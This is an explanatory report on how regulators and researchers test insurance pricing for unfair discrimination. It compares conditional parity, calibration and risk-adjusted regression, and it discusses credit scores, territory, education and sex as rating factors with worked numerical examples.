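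Boonen and colleagues describe the conditional criterion as giving up some fairness between groups in exchange for some actuarial fairness. The main objection is that the criterion allows price gaps that result from injustice reflected in the legitimate factors. If discrimination in housing or employment led more members of one group to drive at night, the criterion would miss the resulting price gap because it compares only people who drive at night equally often. The same applies to driving record if police enforcement is uneven.

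A regulator can remove a suspect factor from the list of legitimate risk factors. This moves the test closer to demographic parity and introduces more of the subsidies that parity requires. Conditional parity is therefore a compromise only to the extent that people agree on the list, and disputes about individual factors are often about how much past injustice insurers should correct.

Baumann and Loi raise a related problem with comparing people of equal risk. Ideally, a test would compare customers with the same true expected loss, but nobody can observe that. Insurers only see whether someone had an accident, which is partly luck. Matching people on all of the insurer's rating factors makes the test trivial to pass, and choosing a shorter list requires a moral judgement that cannot be made from the data alone. Supporters of the conditional criterion can reply that making this judgement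 openly, in a published list, is an advantage.

### Calibration as a rival test

Baumann and Loi argue that regulators should use calibration instead of demographic parity. They start from Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment, which they take to mean that people with the same risk should pay the same price. Suppose group a has one low-risk member and two high-risk members, while group b has two low-risk members and one high-risk member. If prices depend only on risk, the two groups can have the same average price only if low-risk and high-risk people pay the same.

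The rule that like cases be treated alike has a loophole when one group contains a kind of customer that the other lacks. Suppose low-risk people pay $400 and high-risk people pay $800, and the averages are $667 in group a and $533 in group b. Adding one very-low-risk person to group b would make the averages match only if that person paid $1,067. Nobody in group a has the same risk, so this would not technically treat like cases differently, but Baumann and Loi reasonably dismiss it as deeply unfair.

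Since they also reject compulsory uniform prices for ordinary private insurance, they conclude that parity has to give way. Calibration starts from the premium instead. It requires people who pay the same amount to have the same average losses, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | P = p, A = a] = E[Y | P = p, A = b] for every premium p,

where Y is the claims cost. Suppose men and women both pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice as high. The men are getting twice as much insurance for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

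Calibration is easier to check than whether people with the same true risk pay the same price, because an insurer knows both premiums and claims. Baumann and Loi demonstrated a test on a French dataset of 678,013 car insurance policies. They treated the car's age as a protected attribute, predicted claims without it, and sorted customers into equal-sized bins by predicted premium. Within those bins, the prices systematically disadvantaged people whose cars were less than ten years old. Adding the car's age to the model removed the systematic difference and slightly improved its predictions. The result depends on the model and data, and finding no difference would not prove that none existed.

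Calibration and demographic parity usually conflict. Calibration requires people who pay the same premium to have the same average losses in both groups, and parity requires the same share of each group to pay each premium. Both can hold only if the two groups have the same average losses overall. When an insurer achieves parity by charging the safest 70 percent of each group $400, the people paying that price cost $400 on average in group b but $629 in group a. Supporters of calibration would call this discrimination against group b, while supporters of parity would say it is the subsidy they intended.

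Baumann and Loi assume an answer to whether that subsidy is acceptable. Their argument covers private insurance that involves only chance solidarity. It is persuasive for that kind of insurance, but it cannot show that a legislature would be wrong to require risk solidarity. Where a law already makes people with different risks pay the same, as the European ban on pricing by sex does, their main reason for rejecting parity no longer applies.

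Such a ban also makes calibration hard to achieve. In the smoking example, every smoker pays $229 although female smokers cost $241 on average and male smokers $167, so the price is not calibrated by sex. Charging men and women different prices would fix this, but the law forbids it. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) explain in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* that this conflict arises unless the premium already captures all the information the attribute provides about average claims. They therefore limit their method to attributes that insurers may use, such as health or disability status in some markets.

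Calibrated premiums can also be unfair to individuals. An insurer might overcharge some members of a group and undercharge others who pay the same premium, and the errors would cancel out in the average. Baumann and Loi's version allows an insurer to charge everyone far more than expected losses, as long as it does so equally across groups. Denuit and colleagues rule out this general overcharge by also requiring the average loss in each group to equal the premium before expenses, a condition they call multicalibration. Even then, someone whose risk is lower than that of others at the same premium can pay too much.

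### How much accuracy parity costs

How much accuracy an insurer loses by imposing parity depends on its customers. Lindholm and colleagues found this by simulating a portfolio of one million men and women of different ages. They measured the average squared difference between prices and claims, which is lower when prices are more accurate. They then swapped the average ages of the men and women and repeated the exercise.

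| Pricing method | Women 35, men 45 on average | Women 45, men 35 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Uses age and sex | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Uses age but ignores sex | 197.2 | 197.1 |
| Adjusts ages to reach parity | 162.7 | 290.6 |

An error of 100 is unavoidable because claims are partly random. In the first portfolio, reaching parity makes prices more accurate than ignoring sex does. This gain comes from using sex in the price. The adjustment treats women as older and men as younger, which happens to reflect that women cost more than men of the same age. In the second portfolio, the adjustment treats the more expensive group as younger, and the error is much larger.

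Correcting for proxies can also make prices less accurate. Lindholm and colleagues tested the correction from the smoking example on the first portfolio. The corrected price had an error of 217.7, higher than that of the price that ignored sex. It brought in an average of 39.63 units per customer, while claims averaged 41.25, so an insurer would have to make up a shortfall of about 4 percent.

Boonen and colleagues compared methods on real data from 100,000 car insurance policies, with sex as the protected attribute. They used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They measured fairness between groups by dividing women's average predicted premium by men's, a ratio proposed by Xin and Huang. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

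| Pricing method | Error | Women's average premium as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 459.1 | 74% |
| Leaves sex out | 462.4 | 89% |
| Removes the part of each factor related to sex | 465.8 | 95% |
| Aligns men's and women's price distributions | 461.3 | 89% |
| Combines two methods | 462.7 | 94% |

Switching from the first method to the third raises the error by only 1.5 percent, but it raises women's average premium by 27 percent relative to men's. The error changes little mainly because individual claims are very hard to predict under any method. A small loss of accuracy can therefore accompany a large change in what customers pay.

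The fourth result is odd because aligning the distributions should bring the ratio close to 100 percent by construction. Boonen and colleagues suggest that the method falls short because the model still relies on proxies, but the final adjustment should remove the gap whatever its cause. The shortfall may come from how they estimated or applied the adjustment, so the 89 percent is weak evidence of what the method can achieve.

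The combined method uses a neural network to mix the third method with one that adjusts past claims to account for sex. An optimisation procedure searches for mixes that balance accuracy, similar prices for similar people and two other kinds of fairness. The researchers then pick one mix using weights they set, so a regulator with different priorities might choose another.

The fairer prices moved money between customers in ways that group averages do not show. In the dataset of 100,000 policies, young women paid more than their predicted cost and young men paid less. In a second dataset of 17,001 policies, most methods instead made younger customers subsidise older customers of the same sex.

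To look for adverse selection, Boonen and colleagues compared several of the fairer prices with prices that left out sex, and checked the past claims of customers whose premiums would fall. With a traditional regression model, the lower prices tended to go to low-risk customers, which would suit an insurer, but with XGBoost they tended to go to high-risk customers. The study did not follow anyone who changed insurers, so it measures the incentive to switch and not how many customers an insurer would lose.

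## Which risk factors count as legitimate

Not every pricing factor has to count as legitimate in a conditional parity test. A state could let insurers price on credit history, for example, and still object to any racial price gap that results. So regulators need a rule for choosing the legitimate factors.

### Rules for admitting a factor

The easiest rule to apply counts a factor as legitimate if it predicts losses. Insurers generally favour this rule, and it fits the traditional US ban on unfair discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that credit history predicts car insurance claims. Officials of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies then called credit scores an "objective and reliable tool", according to PropertyCasualty360's *FTC sees credit scoring as valid tool* (2007).

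Under one rule, a risk factor is legitimate if it predicts losses. A regulator can check this against claims data without knowing why the factor works. But race and sex can also predict losses, and so can anything closely correlated with them. A customer's native language would therefore be legitimate under this rule even if it predicted claims only because it correlated with race.

A stricter rule accepts a factor only if it causes losses, meaning that changing it would change expected claims. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A fair price to pay*, use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to define direct and indirect discrimination. In a simple example from their 2026 study, the vehicle model affects the cost of claims directly, while credit history is correlated with claims only because income influences both. The stricter rule would therefore accept the vehicle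 model but reject credit history, even if it predicts claims well. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Insurance pricing discrimination causality and fairness* (2023) similarly ties the term "risk factor" to a direct causal effect on claims.

Côté and colleagues also require the surcharge for a legitimate factor to match that factor's own contribution to risk. In the earlier smoking example, smoking could be a legitimate factor, but the surcharge would still be too high because part of it reflected sex.

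A factor can be legitimate under the causal rule even when pricing on it violates demographic parity. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) discusses a car insurer whose customers' driving records are correlated with their religion, although religion does not affect how they drive. Prices based on driving record therefore differ between religious groups, but they pass a causal test because changing a driver's religion would not change the price.

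The main objection is that people can disagree about the causal graph. Hardy, Araiza Iturria and Marriott (2023) develop a causal approach in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* but acknowledge that the graphs are subjective. They add that rough categories and large numbers of variables make causal conclusions less reliable.

The same factor can also mean different things in different groups. In one of their examples, a low credit score indicates a less cautious driver in group a but is unrelated to caution in group b. Suppose a low score adds $200 to expected losses in group a and nothing in group b, and the groups are the same size. If the insurer applies the correction from the smoking example, everyone with a low score pays an extra $100, which overcharges low scorers in group b by $100 and undercharges those in group a by the same amount.

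Another view is that people should pay only for risks they can control. This view appeals to the idea of responsibility that Baumann and Loi discuss, and charging for risky behaviour also gives customers a reason to change it. But control is a matter of degree. A nurse on night shifts can avoid driving at night only by finding another job. Applied strictly, the rule would also exclude age, which Côté and colleagues would allow if there is good evidence that it affects risk.

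Boonen and colleagues favour permitting a factor only if it captures real differences in expected loss, does so consistently across groups, and does not act as a proxy for a protected attribute. This rule does not require proof that the factor causes losses. An analyst can partly check for proxy effects by adding race or sex to a model of claims and seeing how much the factor's effect shrinks. However, many useful factors predict losses partly in their own right and partly as proxies, so someone has to decide how large a proxy effect to allow.

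Finally, lawmakers can name the legitimate factors. Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to base rates mainly on driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order of importance. Colorado's proposed test also names the controls that insurers may use. A published list lets insurers know in advance which factors count, but the list need not follow a consistent principle.

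European law bars insurers from pricing on sex but not on age, though people choose neither and both help predict lifespan. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that lawmakers regarded men and women as in comparable situations. Two people of different ages, however, are not in a comparable situation when they buy life insurance. This explanation describes the lawmakers' choice, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that men and women also differ in relevant ways.

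### Lists that are too short or too long

If the list of legitimate factors leaves out a real risk factor, accurate pricing can look discriminatory. Suppose two groups have the same driving records, but members of group a drive 15,000 miles a year on average and members of group b drive 10,000. Each extra 1,000 miles adds $20 to both expected losses and the price. The insurer also charges renters $100 more than homeowners, although renting doesn't affect expected losses. At every mileage, 60 percent of group a and 20 percent of group b rent.

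| Legitimate factors | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|
| Driving record | $140 |
| Driving record and mileage | $40 |
| Driving record, mileage and home ownership | $0 |

With only driving record on the list, the test counts $100 against the insurer even though it reflects a real difference in risk. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding mileage corrects it and leaves the $40 that comes from the surcharge on renters. Adding home ownership then removes the $40 as well, even though the surcharge has nothing to do with losses. Adding any factor in the pricing formula removes the part of the gap that comes from it, so a long enough list can remove any gap.

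The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this second problem included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that it had little to do with job performance. A regression that compared only Black and white workers with the same education would probably have shown a smaller racial gap. But that comparison would have hidden the effect of the diploma requirement, which was the policy being challenged.

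The same control can be reasonable when the question is whether a manager intentionally treated Black and white workers differently. Comparing workers with the same diploma then helps to separate the manager's choices from the effect of the company's rule, whereas disparate impact cases examine the rule itself. Even in a case about intent, a control can hide the evidence if someone chose the rule in order to discriminate. Jung and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders denied mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Comparing borrowers within the same neighbourhood would reveal no discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by choosing which neighbourhoods to refuse.

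Ayres proposed keeping suspected proxies in the regression but limiting their effect to a level the analyst can justify. In the example, the limit for renting would be zero, because renters do not cost more. Jung and colleagues point out that such limits are hard to set and defend in practice. In their own method, they try to derive the limits from data.

### Adjusting for estimated risk instead of a list

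Jung and colleagues call their method risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first estimates each person's risk from all the available information, including the protected attribute and possible proxies, and then compares how people with the same estimated risk fare across groups. Finally, the analyst checks how much the result could change if the decision-maker knew something relevant that is missing from the data.

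For insurance, let Z be everything the insurer knows about a customer apart from the protected attribute A, and let Y be the claims cost. Estimated risk is

R = E[Y | Z, A],

and the adjusted gap at a particular level of risk r is

E[P | R = r, A = a] − E[P | R = r, A = b].

In the mileage example, this gap is $40 at every level of risk. The test allows the insurer to charge for mileage, which affects R because it affects claims, but not to add a surcharge for renting, which does not affect R. The test can be applied without first listing which factors are legitimate.

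Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they believed were carrying weapons. They frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to white pedestrians, where 1 means equal odds.

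| Comparison | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded factors as controls | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Same estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Same estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for every factor hid most of the racial gap. The controls included reasons that officers gave for a stop, such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk made the gap larger than it was without adjustment, because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of Black and 1.7 percent of Hispanic pedestrians).

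The researchers also tested the method on simulated stops, where they knew the true gaps. The simulated frisks did not depend directly on race, but they depended on factors that were poorly matched to risk. Compared with white pedestrians of the same risk, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The regression with every control found almost no gap, while the risk-adjusted regression came close to the true gaps. In the real data, a gap remained for both groups even when the researchers assumed that officers had seen an unrecorded sign that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

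Outcomes are easier to observe in insurance than in policing. Police find out whether someone has a weapon only if they search, but an insurer has claims records for all its customers. But most customers do not claim in a given year, so estimates of individual risk are imprecise. If one group is riskier and the estimates capture only part of the difference, the rest will look like an unjustified price gap.

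An average gap can also hide opposite patterns at different levels of risk. In New York, police frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order reversed at high risk. Similarly, a group of drivers might pay too much when their risk is low and too little when it is high. Whether the average shows a gap then depends on how many people the analyst counts at each level of risk.

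A more basic problem is that the method includes the protected attribute in its estimate of risk. In the smoking example, women cost the insurer $227 on average and paid $203, while men cost $160 and paid $180. Judged by estimated risk, the insurer overcharged men. Yet Lindholm and colleagues found that smoking served as a proxy for sex and raised women's prices. The conclusions conflict because risk adjustment treats women's higher claims as a legitimate reason to charge them more. Where the law forbids pricing on that basis, an insurer that complies could fail the test.

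Leaving the attribute out of the risk estimate avoids this conflict but can make the estimate wrong. Jung and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. In insurance, the choice depends on whether the test should compare prices with actual costs or with the costs an insurer may lawfully consider.

The method also depends on loss records, which can be skewed. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a model that predicted patients' future health spending from their past health costs. The model was biased against Black patients because they had spent less on health services than white patients. Past spending reflects the care patients received, which can be less than the care they needed.

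Car insurance records have similar problems. Hardy and colleagues suggest that wealthier policyholders may claim less often after a loss. If two drivers have the same minor accident and only the poorer one claims, the insurer records higher losses for the poorer driver. The payment is a real cost to the insurer, but it does not show that the poorer driver is more likely to crash. Hardy and colleagues also suggest that insurers may handle claims in a biased way. An insurer that wrongly rejected more claims from one group would record lower losses for that group, making it look less risky.

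Risk adjustment handles errors in factors such as driving record better than errors in claims data. If police ticket one group more often for the same driving, a ticket will predict fewer additional claims in that group, and a model that includes race can learn this. The model can't correct errors in the claims in the same way, because it uses claims as the measure of risk. Disputes about loss data therefore have to be settled before anyone can draw conclusions from a risk-adjusted gap.

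### Credit-based insurance scores

Credit-based insurance scores summarise information such as missed payments, debts and length of credit history. Insurers use them to predict claims, not whether customers will pay their premiums. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied them because Congress asked whether they affected minority and low-income customers and whether they served as proxies for race.

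The agency used policies from five companies that together held 27 percent of the US car insurance market in 2000. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much per car on claims from the tenth of customers with the lowest scores as from the tenth with the highest. After the agency accounted for other risk factors, such as age and driving history, insurers still paid 1.7 times as much for the lowest-scoring tenth.

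Scores also differed widely by race and ethnicity. The median score was at the 23rd percentile of all scores for African American customers, the 32nd for Hispanic customers and the 54th for non-Hispanic white customers. The next table shows how these differences affected predicted claims costs.

| | African Americans | Hispanics |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the lowest tenth of scores | 26% | 19% |
| Share in the highest tenth of scores | 3% | 5% |
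| Increase in predicted claims costs when insurers use scores | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Same increase with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income as controls | 8.9% | 3.5% |

The FTC took the difference between the last two rows as the proxy effect. It accounts for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics. Scores also predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so they were not only a proxy for race or ethnicity. Other factors, including how long a customer had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar proxy effects.

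These results are good evidence that scores are not mainly a proxy for race. They do not show whether scores are a proxy for income, because the FTC had data only on the average income of each neighbourhood. The FTC also could not explain why scores predict claims. Less cautious people might miss more payments and have more accidents, or people with little money might claim for minor damage that others would pay for themselves. Until the reason is known, credit scores meet the prediction rule but not the causal one.

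Consumer groups objected to both credit scoring and the FTC's study of it. According to Insurance Journal's *Consumer group says FTC report proves credit scoring costs minorities* (2007), a lawyer for Consumers Union complained that people with spotless driving records could pay more because of their credit scores, and argued that premiums should depend on accident risk instead of how people pay their bills. Other opponents pointed to people who use cash or whose finances suffer after a medical emergency. In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of downplaying its findings about race.

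Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five FTC commissioners, dissented because she distrusted the underlying data, as insideARM's *Minorities have lower credit scores* reported. Her concern matters because insurers supplied the policy records. But the Texas insurance department had reached similar conclusions in 2004 and 2005 using data from six large insurers. It found that customers with lower scores cost more to insure, and that Black customers' scores were on average 10 to 35 percent worse than white customers'.

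More recently, Côté and colleagues found that credit risk still changed predicted losses in the Québec portfolio described earlier, even after they had included the other variables. They estimate that simply removing credit from the formula could leave a small group of customers paying 15 to 30 percent too much because of proxy effects.

Insurers argue that scores let them price risks accurately and accept customers they might otherwise refuse. The FTC found no data showing how much scores had expanded choice, but it compared how many drivers had to use state-run programmes because no private insurer would accept them. From 1996 to 2003, the trend was almost the same in states that allowed scores and states that did not. Scores do not seem to have disrupted the market, but the comparison gives little support to the claim that they made insurance easier to get.

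US states differ on whether insurers may use credit information. According to the FTC, as of June 2006 Hawaii banned it in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned it through their control over rates. Another 27 states had laws that followed or closely resembled a model law forbidding insurers to raise rates or refuse a policy solely because of credit. The model law still lets insurers use credit alongside other factors, so it does little to reduce a price gap that credit causes.

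### Territory

Where people live affects how often they crash, what repairs cost and how likely their cars are to be stolen, so the causal case for using territory is often stronger than the case for using credit. But zip codes also reflect residential segregation, and residents have little control over the risks around them. Jung and colleagues use zip codes to illustrate how excluding a factor can ignore a real risk, while including it can hide racial bias.

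Hardy and colleagues studied car insurance in Wisconsin, where Milwaukee has a history of redlining. Premiums were roughly 50 to 100 percent higher in predominantly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, and population density did not seem to explain the difference. The researchers then simulated a portfolio of drivers to match the state's population, premiums and accident records.

| | White drivers | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers |
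|---|---|---|---|
| Live in urban areas | 24% | 86% | 63% |
| Claims per year | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Average claim | $6,536 | $5,282 | $5,803 |
| Expected loss | $1,227 | $1,058 | $1,115 |

Black drivers in the simulation claim slightly more often, but their claims are smaller, so they cost 14 percent less to insure than white drivers. An insurer that used the right claim rates but assumed an average claim of $6,388 for everyone would estimate the expected loss at about $1,278 for Black drivers, which is 21 percent too high, and about $1,195 for white drivers, which is 3 percent too low. A no-claims discount can have a similar effect because it depends on the number of claims, not their size.

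Hardy and colleagues found that using zip codes reduced indirect discrimination. They ran three tests for it on four models of claim size. The model with no rating factors failed all three, as did the model that used only the type of car. A third model used every rating factor except zip code, which it replaced with the area's average income, and it failed one test. The model with every rating factor, including zip code, passed all three. Removing zip code can therefore hurt the group that the removal is supposed to protect.

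The simulation shows that higher premiums in minority neighbourhoods are not enough to establish that residents cost more to insure. It does not prove that Milwaukee's actual premiums are too high, because it relies on accidents that police attended, which would miss many minor collisions as well as thefts, and on assumptions about how risk factors are related.

ProPublica's investigation made a similar complaint about minority neighbourhoods in several states. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, rejected the complaint as "inaccurate" and "unfair" in the title of a reply cited by Huang and Hooker. Insurers defend territorial pricing because losses differ between places. The FTC warned that if insurers had to charge the same everywhere, they would have a reason to avoid riskier areas, for example by not opening offices or advertising there. A ban on territorial pricing might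 therefore reduce the choice of insurers in the neighbourhoods it was meant to help.

Most US states allowed car insurers to price by location at the time of the FTC's report. California also allows it, but Proposition 103 requires insurers to give more weight to driving record, mileage and driving experience. Michigan's 2019 car insurance reform bars zip codes but lets insurers define territories in other ways. The ban may stop insurers from using very small territories, but larger ones can still follow patterns of segregation.

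### Occupation and education

Some car insurers charge less to people with degrees or professional jobs, arguing that these customers make fewer or smaller claims. There is less public evidence to check this than there is for credit, because insurers usually keep their loss studies private. Even a strong correlation would not explain why education or occupation predicts claims. A delivery driver's job directly increases time on the road, but a degree might predict claims because graduates have higher incomes or drive less.

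Mileage can explain part of the link between occupation and claims. If office workers claim less only because they drive less, an insurer that measures mileage accurately has no further reason to ask about their jobs. If occupation still predicts claims after accounting for mileage, the remaining effect needs another explanation. The same test applies to education, with the added problem that a degree usually reflects opportunities people had many years earlier.

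Education and occupation also differ between protected groups. White Americans are more likely than Black or Hispanic Americans to have a degree, and Côté and colleagues note that occupation often reflects gender. Consumer advocates object that pricing on these factors penalises working-class drivers regardless of their driving record. As with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, controlling for education would hide the racial effect of a price based on education, and whether the price is justified depends on how well education predicts the relevant outcome.

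A 2017 New York regulation bars insurers from using education or occupation in car insurance unless they show the regulator that the resulting rates are not unfairly discriminatory. Michigan's 2019 reform bans both factors outright. New York's approach suits cases like the delivery driver's, where an insurer could show a direct link to risk, but it does less to reduce a racial price gap if the regulator accepts accurate loss predictions as sufficient proof.

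### Sex

Sex predicts losses in several kinds of insurance, but which sex is the higher risk depends on the kind. *Injustice by generalization*, a legal commentary, points out that men are a significantly higher risk in life insurance. Women live longer on average, so a lifetime pension costs more to provide for them. Hardy and colleagues imagine a man and a woman with identical careers who retire at 65 with $1 million each. The man can buy a pension of $6,500 a month and the woman only $5,000.

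A 2004 European directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different prices under new contracts, but let member states permit the differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Every member state used this exemption for at least one type of insurance. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged it, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down, ruling that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ban has applied to new contracts without exception since 21 December 2012.

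Insurers argued that they had no good substitute for sex in pricing. Vidonja (2011), in *An insurers perspective*, argued that sex remained a key risk factor when all else was equal, and that information about people's lifestyles was harder to obtain, less stable and more intrusive. He warned that insurers might raise premiums or withdraw products. The court treated equal prices as the purpose of the law, so better evidence that sex predicts losses could not have saved the exemption.

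The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers may charge more for a large engine, even if men are more likely to have one, but they may not price on a driver's height or weight. Denuit and colleagues interpret the guidelines as banning features that correlate with sex but have no effect on claims. Men may still pay more on average because they drive more powerful cars over longer distances.

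This rule separates engine size from body weight fairly well, but it is less helpful when a factor has a real effect and is also a proxy for sex. Suppose large engines add 10 percent to claims among both men and women, but an insurer that leaves sex out of its pricing charges 20 percent more for large engines because most of their owners are men and men claim more. Engine size is a true risk factor, so the guidelines would seem to allow the insurer to use it. Côté and colleagues' causal rule would limit the surcharge to 10 percent.

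European insurers could measure the difference, because the guidelines let them keep collecting data on sex for purposes such as monitoring their mix of customers and calculating reserves, as long as individual prices do not depend on it. Many US insurers face no such restriction. Most states allowed them to price car insurance by sex when the FTC reported, although California has barred this since 2019 and Michigan's reform also prohibits it.

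## Measuring the adjusted gap with a regression

Once a regulator has chosen the legitimate factors, an analyst can compare what two groups pay when those factors are equal. Analysts usually do this with a regression, which reduces the comparison to a single number. This requires several simplifications, each of which can hide a price gap or change its size.

### Why whole distributions cannot be checked

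In its full form, conditional demographic parity requires both groups to have the same distribution of premiums at every combination of legitimate factors. Ten factors with five levels each have almost 10 million combinations. An insurer with a million customers would have none in most of these combinations, and few would contain enough people from both groups to compare average premiums, let alone distributions.

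No test can solve this problem without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this for continuous data in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent under every pattern of prices that satisfies the criterion, it has at most a 5 percent chance of detecting any given violation, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5 percent of the time.

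Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, showed that discrete factors can cause the same difficulty if the same combination of levels rarely recurs. With 1,000 customers and 18 independent factors, each with ten equally common levels, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would, by their formula, detect a violation at most about 6.5 percent of the time.

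When every customer has a unique combination of factors, the factors could account for any price difference. Suppose the only Black driver with a particular record, car and mileage pays $700, and the most similar white driver pays $600. The insurer may be charging more because of something related to race, or its formula may add $100 at that exact mileage, and the data would look the same in either case.

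Few pricing formulas charge $100 more for 10,100 miles than for 10,000, so an analyst can reasonably assume that customers with similar risk factors face similar prices. Kim and colleagues study a method that relies on this assumption. The analyst sorts customers into bins with similar risk factors, shuffles the group labels within each bin many times, and checks whether the actual price gap is larger than nearly all the gaps produced by shuffling. Wide bins can cause false positives because they mix customers who differ in risk, while narrow bins may contain too few customers to detect a real gap.

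### From distributions to averages

Regulators and researchers usually settle for a weaker requirement, the mean-based relaxation, under which only average premiums have to match:

E[P | X = x, A = a] = E[P | X = x, A = b] for every combination x.

Huang and Hooker find this version in the main regulatory proposals, and Boonen and colleagues treat it as the definition of conditional demographic parity. Under this definition, the spread of prices around the average may still differ between groups.

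Averages take less data to estimate than distributions, but a combination of factors with no members of group a still has no average for group a. Huang and Hooker therefore also assume that the gap is the same at every combination. The analyst can then pool all customers to estimate one gap.

### The regression equation

The standard regression is

P = μ + β·1(A = a) + γ′X + ε.

P is the premium of one policy or quote, and 1(A = a) equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b. X contains the legitimate factors, which are the control variables, and γ contains a coefficient for each. The constant μ is the starting price, and ε is the part of the premium not captured by the other terms. The analyst chooses the values of μ, β and γ that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

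Suppose X consists of accidents and annual mileage, and the fitted equation is

P = $350 + $40·1(A = a) + $180 × accidents + $12 × thousands of miles.

For someone with no accidents who drives 10,000 miles, the equation predicts $470 in group b and $510 in group a. With one accident, the predictions are $650 and $690. The coefficient β is this $40 difference. It is the same for safe and risky drivers because the equation has no term that lets it vary.

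X leaves out factors that the insurer uses but the regulator has not approved, such as territory in the earlier example. The part of the price gap that comes from these factors shows up in β, as the test intends, and the rest of their effect goes into ε. Because an insurer's formula always gives the same customer the same quote, ε does not represent chance, unlike the error term in many regressions. This affects how to calculate the margin of error for β.

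The way a factor enters the equation matters too. Suppose two groups pay identical prices at every age, but their ages are distributed differently.

| Age | Premium in both groups | Share of group a | Share of group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $900 | 40% | 10% |
| 40 | $500 | 20% | 80% |
| 60 | $500 | 40% | 10% |

Group a pays $660 on average and group b pays $540. If the regression controls for age as a single number, it fits a straight line through prices that fall with age and then level off. Both groups have an average age of 40, so this control leaves β at the full $120, even though people of the same age pay the same price in both groups. With a separate control for each age, β is zero. An insurer could fail a test because an analyst assumed a straight line, or pass one if the error hid a real gap.

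### The log version and price ratios

Since insurers mostly set prices by multiplying, a gap is often easier to express as a percentage. The log version of the regression replaces the premium with its natural logarithm:

log P = μ + β·1(A = a) + γ′X + ε.

Adding β to the logarithm of the price multiplies the price by exp(β), so exp(β) is the ratio of group a's price to group b's at equal values of X.

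Huang and Hooker used this version for the Illinois quotes described earlier. For one insurer, Metropolitan Property and Casualty, β was 0.356. The price ratio is exp(0.356), or about 1.427, so after the adjustment its quotes were 42.7 percent higher in zip codes with mostly non-white residents. Reading the coefficient directly as 35.6 percent would understate the gap. This error is smaller when the coefficient is small. The smallest coefficient among the 34 insurers was 0.087, which corresponds to a gap of 9.1 percent.

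To convert the ratio to dollars, the researchers multiplied the percentage by the average premium:

$370 × (1.427 − 1) = $158 a year.

Using the average premium of $370 across all 34 insurers understates the dollar gap at an insurer with higher prices. At an insurer whose average premium was $500, the same coefficient would mean a gap of $214.

The dollar version assumes that the gap is the same dollar amount at every premium level, while the log version assumes that it is the same percentage. If an insurer's formula effectively adds 10 percent to group a's prices, the gap is $40 on a $400 premium and $80 on an $800 premium. The log version describes this pattern well, while the dollar version averages the two gaps.

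### What one average hides

Suppose an insurer has two risk classes of equal size, and half the customers in each class belong to group a.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | $460 | $400 | +$60 |
| High risk | $740 | $800 | −$60 |

The dollar regression gives a coefficient of exactly zero, yet the prices violate the mean-based relaxation in both classes. Low-risk members of group a pay 15 percent more than low-risk members of group b, and the discount for high-risk members of group a does not lower what the low-risk members pay. An analyst who ran the log version on the same prices would report that group a pays 3 percent more instead of reporting no gap. The log version gives a ratio of 1.03 because $60 is a larger percentage of $400 than of $800.

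The constant-gap assumption is wrong in that example, but a coefficient of zero can be misleading even when the assumption holds, because averages don't show how prices are spread. Suppose everyone in group b in a given risk class pays $600. In group a, half live in a cheap territory and pay $400, and half live in an expensive one and pay $800. Both groups average $600, so the mean-based relaxation holds. The full criterion fails because half of group a pays $200 more than anyone in group b with the same legitimate factors.

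The log version also produces a gap between these groups, putting group a's price 6 percent below group b's. It compares averages of logarithms, which give less weight to high prices, so a wider spread of prices in one group can make that group look undercharged.

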